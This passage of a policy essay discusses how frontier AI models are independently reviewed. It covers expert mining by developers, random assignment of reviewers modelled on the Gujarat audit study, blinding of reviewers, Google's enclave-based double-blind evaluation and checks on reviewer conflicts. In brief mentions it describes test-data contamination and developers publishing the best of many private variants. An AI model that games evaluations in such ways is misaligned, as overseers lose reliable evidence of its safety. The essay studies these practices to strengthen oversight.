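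The harder case was "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT produce erotica. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced it hours after the company introduced the council. All eight members warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way to access the feature, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. OpenAI continued to develop adult mode.

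OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely in March 2026. The council got the result it wanted but probably wasn't the main cause. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that staff also objected, that the models produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out, and that investors saw little to gain. It suggests the investors' objection may have been decisive. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

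One of the council's warnings was a factual claim that specialists could test. Engadget reports that OpenAI's age-checking system at one point mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. Specialists can measure that error rate without taking a view on erotica, but deciding whether 12%, or even 1%, is acceptable requires such a view.

### Using a panel and specialists in sequence

The broad panel should come first, while engineers can still change the model. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 and found no serious risk from the model acting on its own. But according to OpenAI, METR warned that if it had found such a risk, the best time to act would already have passed, because the danger would have begun with internal use.

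The developer then groups the panel's reports and removes duplicates. Once new reports mostly repeat old ones, the developer should bring in a different kind of tester or stop collecting reports. It turns each serious finding into a claim that testing could disprove, and gives it to two or three specialists with deep access and enough time. The specialists also need control over their methods. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI suggested ways to get the model's best performance, but SecureBio decided how to measits biological risk.

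A panel's judgement can also become a test that others can repeat. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a benchmark that more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped build. It scores a model's replies in realistic conversations. Deciding what counts as a good reply takes many kinds of experience, but a small team can then run the test on each new checkpoint. If the results raise a question about values, the developer can take them back to a broad group, whose members will have the same results to discuss.

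OpenAI followed part of this sequence with GPT-4o. It dealt with the imitated voices by using a filter that checks whether the model is speaking in an approved voice, and reported that the filter caught every meaningful deviation in internal tests. Two or three outside speech specialists could have checked that claim.

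## Having a third party choose the reviewers

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) note in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that leading AI companies choose and pay for their own outside evaluations. A reviewer who wants to be hired again therefore has a reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that couldn't get a top rating for its mortgage securities from one agency would try another.

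AI developers don't have many reviewers to choose from. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and finds that 68% were internal. The same few outside organisations work with different developers, and some get money from the developers whose models they help to evaluate.

### Consulting five experts and showing one

A developer can get a misleading review even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, but the evidence is hard to interpret, and each qualified reviewer has a 30% chance of concluding that the model is safe. The developer privately consults five of them, planning to publish only a favourable review. The chance that all five object is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so the chance of at least one favourable review is 83%. With ten reviewers, that chance rises to 97%.

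This means a favourable review gives the public almost no evidence that a model is safe. Suppose each reviewer would also pass a safe model 90% of the time. After one favourable opinion from a randomly chosen reviewer, an undecided reader should be 75% confident that the model is safe. If the opinion is the best of five, the reader should be only 55% confident, because a dangerous model would get at least one favourable opinion almost as often as a safe model.

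The 83% figure holds only if the reviewers err independently, but they read the same evidence and will often make the same mistake. Suppose that for half of all dangerous models, each reviewer has a 10% chance of passing the model, and for the other half, a 50% chance. The average is still 30%, but five consultations produce at least one favourable view 69% of the time, which is still more than enough to tempt a developer.

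Lawyers can hire several experts on the same question and let only the most helpful one testify. Gelbach (2014) calls this "expert mining" in *Expert Mining and Required Disclosure*. US federal rules shield the other experts' opinions almost completely, so courts may not know how common the practice is.

Gelbach compares expert mining to repeating a soil test until it gives the result the client wants. If the test misses real contamination 25% of the time, a polluter who runs it ten times has a 94% chance of getting at least one clean result. If it wrongly finds contamination in clean soil only 5% of the time, the polluter's opponent needs about 15 tests to have a better-than-even chance of a false alarm. Mining takes fewer tries for whichever side benefits from the more common error. In AI reviews that side is probably the developer, because reviewers can usually demonstrate a dangerous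 ability they have found, which makes false alarms less common than misses.

The judge Richard Posner suggested making lawyers name every expert they approached. Gelbach thinks this would discourage lawyers from trying several experts to find a favourable opinion, but wouldn't end the practice, because a mixed record can still help the side that paid for it. Suppose a soil test gives false alarms 5% of the time and misses contamination 20% of the time, and two tests disagree. Someone who initially thought contamination was as likely as not should now think it 77% likely, because the test misses contamination more often than it gives false alarms. Likewise, one warning and one favourable opinion about an AI system do not necessarily cancel out.

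Courts could go further and exclude every expert after the first. That would end expert mining, but Gelbach is unsure whether it would be worth the lost information. For AI reviews, the loss would outweigh the benefit, since a second reviewer may find a danger that the first one missed.

Robertson objects in *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution* that counting consultations doesn't catch a lawyer who picks a favourable expert on the first try. A competent lawyer can do this because experts have track records. He cites a study of doctors who often testified in lawsuits over brain injuries at birth, in which only 21% came close to working equally for both sides. A developer could pick a favourable AI reviewer just as easily, since many have published their views on risk.

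For lawsuits, Robertson proposes that an intermediary pick the expert at random from a screened list, without telling the expert which side is asking. A litigant could keep an unfavourable opinion secret, but anyone who used a favourable one would have to disclose all the others obtained through the intermediary. Allowing this secrecy makes sense in a lawsuit because the scheme has to attract litigants who are free not to use it. It would be dangerous for AI because a developer could receive three warnings, abandon the review and launch anyway.

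### How the arrangement would work

An intermediary could combine a random draw, which prevents handpicking, with a public record of consultations, which exposes mining:

1. **Build a roster.** The intermediary publishes entry criteria, such as a record of good work and strong security, and admits reviewers by subject. A good judge of virology tests may know nothing about cyberattacks.
2. **Record the request.** The developer submits its question, the model version and a deadline. The intermediary records these before any reviewer sees the model, so the developer can't later pretend that a disappointing review never happened.
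3. **Remove people with conflicts.** Kalkar and colleagues would exclude anyone who owns shares in the developer or whose immediate family does. The developer may object to a reviewer for a stated reason, but may not suggest a replacement.
4. **Draw a name.** The intermediary picks at random or takes the next reviewer in rotation. A random draw is safer, because a developer that knows whose turn is next can time its request.
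5. **Pay a fixed fee from a common fund.** The intermediary sets the fee in advance, high enough to cover careful work, and pays it whatever the reviewer concludes.
6. **Publish the register.** Each entry gives the question, the reviewer, the date and whether the reviewer finished. The developer can still ask for a second opinion, but readers will know about both.
7. **Re-check a sample.** Another reviewer repeats part of the work. Kalkar and colleagues would re-check some reviews at random, along with high-stakes ones and any that drew credible complaints.

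The register can't show consultations that bypass the intermediary, so the developer should also sign an attestation, a formal statement that it has consulted no other outsider on the question. This still relies on the developer's honesty, but a false signed statement is riskier for the developer than silence.

Because there are so few reviews, the intermediary would also need to re-check a large share of them. If it re-checks 20%, a reviewer who does three reviews a year has a 49% chance of facing at least one re-check. At 50%, the chance is 88%.

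### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested several of these steps together in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to submit a yearly pollution audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator already recertified audit teams every two years, barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could strike off auditors who cheated. Yet plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper one cost around $800 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

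The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. Roughly half kept the old system, and the rest got a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-measurements. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

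Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the two groups:

| Measure | Plant chose its auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne-particle readings just under the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to re-measurement | 19% | 14% |
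| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

("Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.) False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants they had been assigned. The new system therefore changed how auditors behaved, and didn't merely attract more honest ones.

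The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all of the drop came from cleaner water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. This result is less solid than the one on false reports, because a few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because they faced the regulator's harshest penalties, such as having their electricity disconnected.

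Every plant in the treatment group got every part of the new system, so it is hard to tell which parts were effective. Reported pollution at those plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but something else might have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that a recent re-check made auditors more accurate at plants under the old system, but not at plants under the new one, where auditors already expected re-checks. There is no similar evidence for the separate effects of the random draw or the common fund.

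Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Even with re-checks, an auditor still gains from a reputation for leniency unless assignment is random, and an auditor whose work isn't re-checked can pocket a higher fee. An AI developer that adopted only random assignment therefore couldn't cite Gujarat as evidence that random assignment works on its own. A roster with entry criteria and rotation would be weaker still, because Gujarat had roughly that system when 29% of the readings were false.

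Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. According to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by the economists' research network, J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the regulator can choose who audits a plant, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new rules also require someone to double-check the auditors' work.

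AI reviews can be harder to check than pollution audits. Another laboratory can measure the same chimney ten days later and get a comparable number. An intermediary could re-check an AI test score similarly, but there may be no agreed answer on whether a safety argument holds up. In that case, paying reviewers a bonus for agreeing with a second reviewer would reward conformity instead of accuracy. Gujarat's plants also faced a regulator that could shut them down, and without such a threat an honest review may change very little.

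### Proposals for AI, and what exists so far

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would select and pay reviewers. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with input from industry and civil society and rotate reviewers after a set period. The Frontier Model Forum could start the fund by expanding its AI Safety Fund.

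A voluntary fund would be quicker to set up than one that needs new legislation, but a developer unhappy with its reviews could stop paying. Kalkar and colleagues point to a similar weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still relies on Meta for further funding. Kalkar and colleagues would instead have the law require developers to pay, and would keep both developers and reviewers out of the fund's management. Part of the money would go into a reserve for re-checks that neither group could veto.

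A broker would have a smaller role, matching reviewers with developers and helping them agree on terms without necessarily controlling the money. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, includes brokering among twelve ways for public bodies to support a market in AI evaluations. A broker could help a small university team reach a developer that has never heard of it. But the developer would still be choosing its own reviewer if it could reject every suggestion until it got one it liked.

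A public body could also choose the reviewers. The UK's financial regulator can order an expert review of a company and appoint the reviewer itself, while the company pays. Thurnherr and colleagues cite research on nine auditing systems in which governments or their appointed private reviewers tended to do more of the auditing where risks were high and information was sensitive. According to the same research, too much government involvement can make reviews less efficient.

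Very little of this exists yet, at least in the United States:

| Part of the arrangement | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Official roster | California has a law for approving reviewers, and Connecticut has created a pilot for up to five. Neither scheme is compulsory for developers. |
| Assignment by a third party | Proposed. Leading developers still choose. |
| Payment from a common fund | Proposed. Developers, philanthropists and governments fund reviewers separately. |
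| Register of consultations | California will make AI auditors register by 2029, but that is a list of auditors, not of consultations. |
| Routine re-checks | Proposed. |

Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent, but Kalkar and colleagues don't mention any body that would assign the auditors.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that even a complete system would depend on access, which developers control. An intermediary's draw is not binding unless the developer has promised in advance to admit whoever is picked, or the law requires the developer to do so.

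### Objections

The most serious objection is that too few people are qualified. Many of them have worked for a developer or know people who do, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that excluding everyone with such a connection would be impractical. A random draw still helps when the list is short. If two of ten qualified reviewers are lenient and the developer knows which, it can pick a lenient one every time, whereas a draw would pick one only 20% of the time. But if all ten share the same blind spot, a draw can't avoid it. Kalkar and colleagues would use part of the fund to train newcomers, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also calls for rapid growth in the number of auditors, but that will take years.

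The developer may also know better than the intermediary which experts are good, so it should be able to describe the expertise it needs in as much detail as it likes, provided it doesn't name anyone or write a description that only one person fits.

Security vetting is easier to deal with. An intermediary can't pick a stranger and immediately give them access to an unreleased model, but it can vet everyone on the roster beforehand. Some work on biological weapons also requires government clearance, and a public body may be the only sensible choice for selecting those reviewers. Thurnherr and colleagues caution against overstating this, since much of the work on building biology tests needs no classified information.

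Developers will also worry about trade secrets, especially if a reviewer might examine a competitor the next month. Confidentiality agreements and controlled computer systems reduce the risk, and a reviewer who leaks could lose their place on the roster. Four competitors have already accepted some of this risk by giving METR access to their internal models in the same month. Still, each had agreed to work with METR, and they might reasonably be more nervous about a reviewer they had never met.

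The last objection is that a newly drawn reviewer starts slowly. METR had only 10 business days with Mythos 5.1, and a newcomer could spend half of that learning the developer's tools. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* likewise says that rotating reviewers reduces continuity. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business. An intermediary for AI reviews could draw a reviewer early in training and keep them for, say, two years, with a fixed end date so that the developer can't reward a friendly reviewer with an extension.

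A developer could try a modest version of this without a new law. It could give a university a list of every specialist it would accept, deposit the fee, and let the university draw a name. The developer could also publish the names of everyone it consulted, so that readers would know if it had sought other opinions. It could still leave its harshest critics off the list, but it could no longer pick the most lenient person on it.

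## Blinding the review

Even a reviewer the developer did not choose may guess which answer the developer wants and lean towards it, often without noticing. Blinding means hiding such information from anyone whose judgement it could bias. In a blinded drug trial, for example, patients don't know whether they are taking the drug or a dummy pill, so their hopes affect both groups equally.

An AI review involves at least four facts that someone could hide:

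| Fact to hide | From whom | What hiding it prevents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the client is | Reviewer | Loyalty, grudges, hope of more work | Reviewers may recognise the model |
| Which answer the client wants | Reviewer | Reading unclear evidence the client's way | Every developer wants to hear that its model is safe |
| Who the reviewer is | Developer | Picking, lobbying or punishing a reviewer | Security checks and conversations with staff |
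| What the test contains | Developer | Training the model on the questions | The developer can't spot faulty questions |

"Double-blind" can mean different things. Robertson's scheme for court experts hides the client and the expert from each other. In the "double-blind" test of a Gemini model that Google ran in 2026, the test questions and the model's weights were secret, but everyone knew who the other participants were.

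### What knowing the client does to experts

Lawyers tend to hire experts who already agree with them, so court records can't easily show whether a client also changes an expert's opinion. To find out, Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013) assigned experts to sides at random for *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*

Researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists two days of free training in two tools for judging how dangerous a sex offender is. The PCL-R, a checklist of psychopathic traits, leaves a lot to the scorer's judgement, while the Static-99R is more structured. In return, the experts agreed to come back a few weeks later and score files for what they thought was a real legal case. Of the 118 who signed up, 108 returned. Each first spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer who claimed to represent either the prosecution or the defence. The Association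 for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the lawyer made slightly slanted remarks and hinted at more paid work. Everyone then scored the same files, for about $100 each.

The prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than the defence's experts did, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. The prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of all possible pairings of a prosecution expert with a defence expert. Ordinary scoring error would produce a gap that large, in that direction, less than 3% of the time. The Static-99R showed a similar but weaker pattern, with comparable gaps in 18% to 20% of pairings.

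The largest effect size was 0.85, meaning that the two groups' averages were 0.85 standard deviations apart. With a gap that size, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

Murrie's team later sent the experts their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to this bias. Public employees blamed private practitioners, and older experts blamed younger ones. Murrie told Pacific Standard that "everybody thought it was somebody who was unlike them." So if someone reviewing an AI system sincerely believes they are impartial, that is weak evidence that they are.

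Each expert learned who the client was, heard what the client wanted and got a hint of future work all at once, so the experiment can't show which of these influenced their judgments. It also had no neutral group, so one side's experts may have shifted their judgments much more than the other's.

*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) did include a neutral group. The study asked 159 people with training in judging witnesses, more than half of them still students, to assess an allegation of child sexual abuse. Each took the role of an expert working for the defence, for lawyers supporting the prosecution, or, in the neutral group, for the court. The three groups' credibility ratings did not differ significantly, although the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. But the defence's experts put more emphasis on evidence against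 the allegation than the prosecution side's experts did. So a reviewer's verdict may look impartial even when the evidence they emphasise favours the client.

Half the participants also used a structured method, comparing each piece of evidence with every competing explanation in a grid, but it made no significant difference. Otzipka and Volbert describe earlier experiments in which telling people to consider both sides did not remove the bias either. Hiding the client's identity is more promising than asking reviewers to ignore it.

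### Blind experts in court

Robertson (2010), in *Blind Expertise*, proposed hiding the client from medical and other experts in American lawsuits. The procedure works like this:

1. A litigant approaches an intermediary without telling the court or the other side. The litigant supplies the question, the case file, the qualifications the expert needs and an hourly rate, and pays in advance.
2. The intermediary picks a qualified expert from a screened pool of people willing to testify for either side.
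3. The expert writes a report without knowing who asked for it.
4. The intermediary passes the report to the litigant, but keeps the expert's name secret.
5. If the litigant wants to use the report, the intermediary reveals the name and the litigant hires the expert to testify. The expert has already committed to an opinion in writing, so the lawyer has less room to reshape it. The litigant must also disclose any other blinded opinions on the same question.
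6. If the litigant dislikes the report, it can stay secret. The litigant can then settle the case or hire an ordinary expert.

The secrecy is meant to attract litigants, since the scheme is voluntary. They risk little more than the fee and may learn early that their case is weak.

Robertson also expects few litigants to ask for a second blinded opinion after an unfavorable one. It would cost money and probably match the first. Even if it didn't, a jury would hear two blinded experts contradict each other, and the litigant would usually do better with one ordinary expert and no mention of the blinded one.

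Gelbach thinks some litigants would try again anyway, because conflicting opinions don't always cancel out. Robertson replies that jurors would need to know how often experts err in each direction, and that hardly anyone has measured this for, say, doctors judging another doctor's care. He seems right about most cases. The two agree that jurors could still weigh the blinded opinions fairly, since they would hear about every opinion. A later version of the scheme, in the Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts*, avoids the dispute by barring litigants from returning to the pool.

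Another critic, in Schachtman Law's *Law Reviews and Altered States of Reality*, objects that the scheme deprives litigants of control over their cases. This would be a serious problem if courts made blinding compulsory, but under Robertson's version a litigant can ignore the scheme or discard its result. The litigant arguably keeps too much control, because the litigant assembles the file that the expert sees, and a one-sided file can mislead a blinded expert as easily as anyone else.

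Blinding also doesn't affect who joins the pool. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) asked 206 forensic psychologists whose requests they would accept in death penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty most strongly. None would work only for the prosecution. Another 42 refused such cases altogether, and they too opposed the death penalty more than the 140 who would work for anyone. A pool limited to people willing to work for either side would exclude both groups of opponents. Researchers who think nobody should be building frontier AI may likewise refuse all review work, leaving a pool friendlier to developers than the field as a whole.

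### Persuasive or accurate?

Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged malpractice trial with two medical experts. They randomly varied which expert, if either, was blinded. When neither was blinded, 46% of jurors found the doctor negligent. A blinded expert doubled or halved the odds of that verdict, depending on which side the expert supported. This would change the 46% to about 63% or 30%. Simulated damages also rose or fell by more than $100,000.

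These results measure how persuasive blinded experts are, not whether they are more accurate. The researchers had written negligent care into the case, so a blinded expert for the defence made jurors less likely to reach the right verdict. An AI developer could gain trust in the same way by advertising a "blinded review", even if the reviewer was wrong or had seen too little.

A field study of academic peer review comes closer to testing accuracy. Tim Pleskac and colleagues compared reviews of submissions to a conference on judgement and decision making, with the authors' names either visible or hidden. UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025) reports that hiding the names reduced disparities for Asian first authors, but that women and early-career applicants scored slightly worse. Hiding the names made little difference to the reliability or validity of the reviews. Variation between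 reviewers had by far the largest effect, whether or not they knew the names.

The researchers still recommended hiding the names. The comparison with AI is loose, because conference authors don't pay their reviewers and can't offer them more work. But it suggests that blinding one reviewer doesn't replace hiring a second. Anthropic's three chemists, who disagreed sharply about Mythos 5.1, might have disagreed just as much without knowing whose model it was.

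### Google's double-blind test

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a different kind of blinding, which prevents contamination by keeping test questions away from the developer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that test data had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models.

Reviewers can normally keep their questions from the developer only if they have a copy of the model's weights, which developers rarely hand over. Without a copy, they must send their questions to the developer's computers and trust the developer's promise not to keep them.

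*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) lists four partners in the pilot: Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the benchmark organisation MLCommons, the privacy software nonprofit OpenMined, and AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, previously led policy research at OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

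They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that Google had released the year before. AVERI used MLCommons questions that no model had processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore institute used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

Both sides put their secrets into a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in its memory. In outline, the method works as follows:

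1. One party starts the enclave on a rented cloud computer. This party can switch the enclave off, but gets no other special powers.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of all the software running in the enclave. Before sending anything, each party checks that the fingerprint matches the software it agreed to.
3. The developer sends in the model's weights, and the reviewer sends in the questions, both in encrypted form.
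4. OpenMined's program, PySyft, runs the parties' code only after both have approved it. Either party can black out secret passages, provided the hidden code uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, the reviewer collects the results, and the enclave shuts down and destroys its memory keys.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the reviewers never saw the weights and that Google never saw the questions or the model's responses. OpenMined had tested the idea with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in 2024, but only with public material.

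The pilot didn't fully achieve step 4. Gemini relied on proprietary Google code that would have taken too much engineering to replace, and AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all of it. Google's services also signed and verified the software fingerprint. An enclave protects its users only if the chip maker doesn't conspire against them with the cloud provider, which here was Google. AVERI therefore still had to trust the company whose model it was testing, though much less than if it had sent Google the questions in plain text.

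Trask and colleagues expect the enclave to add less than 5% to the computing work, and say that legal agreements and code review now take the most effort. But the pilot used a single Nvidia H100 chip. The largest models need many connected chips, and extending the method to them is still future work.

None of this blinded the choice of reviewers. Google and its partners agreed to work together before the test, and AVERI's staff graded the responses knowing that they came from Gemini. The enclave would not have stopped Google from inviting only reviewers it expected to be lenient, although there is no sign that Google did so. An enclave also does not prevent a developer from testing many versions and publishing the best score. Trask and colleagues mention a developer that tried 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and then published the top scorer.

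Hiding the questions also prevents the developer from pointing out a broken task or a wrong answer key. The reviewer could reveal a random sample of questions after scoring, let the developer dispute them, and then leave them out of future tests.

### Whether blinding suits frontier AI

Robertson's scheme works because a lawsuit has two sides. If an expert doesn't know which side asked, they can't tell which answer would please the client. In an AI review, every developer wants to hear that its model is safe, so the expert knows which answer would please the client even without knowing the developer's name.

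If an intermediary regularly gave reviewers work from clients with different interests, reviewers could no longer assume that a reassuring report would please the client. An insurer, for example, might want reasons to refuse cover, and a competitor might want evidence for a complaint. There may not yet be enough work from such clients to make reviewers unsure what the client wants.

The developer's name is also hard to hide. Only a few companies build frontier models, and a model's output may name the company that made it. Written evidence can also identify the developer. A file that discusses whether a model has reached "High" capability in biology almost certainly comes from OpenAI. Reviewers with deep access, who use a company's internal tools and interview its staff, will know which company they are reviewing.

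If blinding and access conflict, access should usually take priority, because blinding can reduce a reviewer's bias but can't make up for missing information. The developer can let reviewers investigate openly and blind only the parts that depend heavily on personal judgement, such as scoring how useful a model's answers would be to an attacker. Murrie's results support this division, since the bias was stronger on the more subjective tool.

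Hiding the reviewer from the developer is more practical, at least when the reviewer only reads documents. The intermediary can handle the security checks and relay questions. METR sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions about its risk report, and an intermediary could have passed them on without saying who was asking. Publishing the reviewer's name at the end would let readers judge their expertise. The developer would learn the name too, so it should have no say over that reviewer's next assignment.

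No AI developer appears to have publicly reported using blinded reviewer selection, although one could have done so privately.

Partial forms of blinding are easier for developers to adopt. One is to hide which version of the model wrote each answer. Surge AI, a company that supplies human raters, says that its raters compared models side by side for Microsoft on 1,276 tasks without knowing which was which. Surge was describing its own product, and the raters judged which answers they preferred, not which were safe. But a developer could mix answers from its new model with answers from two older ones and ask biologists to score them all for danger. Afterwards, the biologists should guess which model wrote each answer. If they are right much more than a third of the time, the blinding has failed.

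Wording the questions neutrally takes even less effort. "Please confirm that fine-tuning cannot bring this model up to expert level" gives away the answer the developer wants. The developer could instead ask, "Could fine-tuning bring this model up to expert level, and what evidence would change your mind?", which covers the same claim without suggesting an answer. Reviewers will still know what the developer hopes for, but the instructions won't push them towards it.

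### Planting flaws

An intermediary can also check for bias directly by planting mistakes in the evidence. Software engineers call a similar technique error seeding.

Suppose a developer has graded 200 of its model's answers to biology questions as harmful or harmless, and wants an outsider to check the grades. The intermediary has another biologist add 20 answers with wrong grades. Ten are harmful answers graded harmless, which makes the model look safer than it is, and ten are harmless answers graded harmful. The reviewer knows that the set contains planted mistakes, but not how many or where.

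Now suppose the reviewer catches nine of the ten mistakes that make the model look worse, but only five of the ten that make it look better. This suggests a bias towards the developer. It could also be chance, because an unbiased reviewer who caught 14 of the 20 would favour the developer at least this much about 7% of the time. The intermediary should get a second opinion before accusing anyone.

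The planted mistakes also help estimate how many real ones the reviewer missed. If the reviewer found six real mistakes that make the model look better than it is, and catches about half of such mistakes, there are probably about 12 in total. This estimate is very rough. With only ten planted mistakes of this kind, the reviewer's true catch rate could plausibly be from 19% to 81%, so the total could be between about 7 and 32. Planting more mistakes would narrow the range but take more of the reviewer's time.

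The planted mistakes also need to be as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are easier, the reviewer will seem more thorough than they are, and the estimate of what they missed will be too low. So the person who writes the planted mistakes should know the subject well and shouldn't work for the developer.

The intermediary should tell reviewers about the planting before they agree to take part. Murrie's team could deceive its experts because it needed them only once. Boccaccini, one of the researchers, told Pacific Standard that the experts would probably never believe the team again, even in a follow-up study with no deception. An intermediary with a short list of qualified reviewers needs to keep their trust because it will have to use them again.

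## Checking whether reviewers are independent

Most reviewers will know whose model they are judging, so whoever arranges the review should check whether they have a reason to go easy on its developer. Asking "Are you independent?" is nearly useless, because almost everyone says yes and most of them mean it. Specific questions are harder to get wrong by accident:

| Tie | What to ask | A bad sign |
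|---|---|---|
| Payment | Who pays for the review, and does any of the money depend on the findings? How much of your income comes from this developer? | A bonus or follow-up contract that hinges on a favourable report |
| Equity | Do you, your family or your organisation own shares in the developer? Does it own part of you? | A delayed launch would cost the reviewer real money |
| Other business | What else do you sell to the developer, or together with it? | The other work is worth more than the review |
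| Past and hoped-for jobs | Who on the team has worked there, and on what? Is anyone discussing a job there? | Someone would be judging their own old work, or is in job talks |
| Shared funders and social circles | Who are your largest donors, and what do they own? Who has close friends or family at the developer? | A donor who could end the reviewer's work has a large stake in the developer |
| Shared assumptions about risk | Before seeing the evidence, how likely did you think it was that the model is dangerous? | Everyone on the team gives much the same answer |
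| Continued access | What would you lose if the developer never worked with you again? | The reviewer's other projects rely on the developer's free or early access |

The share of a reviewer's income that comes from one client matters because a small company can depend on a fee that means little to a large one. Koivula and Tlaie point out that many AI reviewers are small enough to be vulnerable. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards when a client such as a listed company supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running, and AI reviewers could start with the same figure. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, under one idea being discussed, developers may stop reviewers who work inside one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but if the rule covered whole organisations,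 it could leave a small reviewer dependent on a single client.

A job that a reviewer hopes to get from the developer is harder to spot than a past one, and probably does more harm because the reviewer still has something to gain. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, compares the flow of outside experts into AI companies to the revolving door between regulators and industry. Median salaries for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics range from $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times that. A professor may worry about offending a future employer even before applying for a job. A reviewer could promise not to work for the developer for a year after the report, although some good candidates would refuse.

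Shared assumptions can affect even a reviewer who has no connection to the developer. Suppose two reviewers see test results that are three times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. One goes from thinking there is a 10% chance of danger to 25%, while the other goes from 50% to 75%. They agree about the evidence, but one report will sound reassuring and the other alarming. If both write down their estimates before seeing the results, readers can tell how much the tests changed them.

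The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* places METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute in one social cluster and quotes their stated aims. Apollo wrote that demonstrations of dangerous AI might convince people to propose safety rules or slow AI progress down. That gives Apollo some reason to find danger, whereas people usually worry that reviewers have reasons to overlook it. The two biases won't neatly cancel out, and reviewers who agree on which dangers matter may all miss the same others.

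### How honest people become biased

These ties can bias reviewers without anyone lying. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms five short cases, each about a company whose accounts fell in a grey area of the rules. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that they worked for a potential investor in the company. Both groups then judged whether the same accounts followed the rules.

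The auditors working for the company approved the accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. If the employer made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, so the evidence isn't overwhelming. But the gap appeared even though the auditors never met a client, had no money at stake and didn't have to defend their answers. They had also just signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias", which should have alerted them to the risk of bias.

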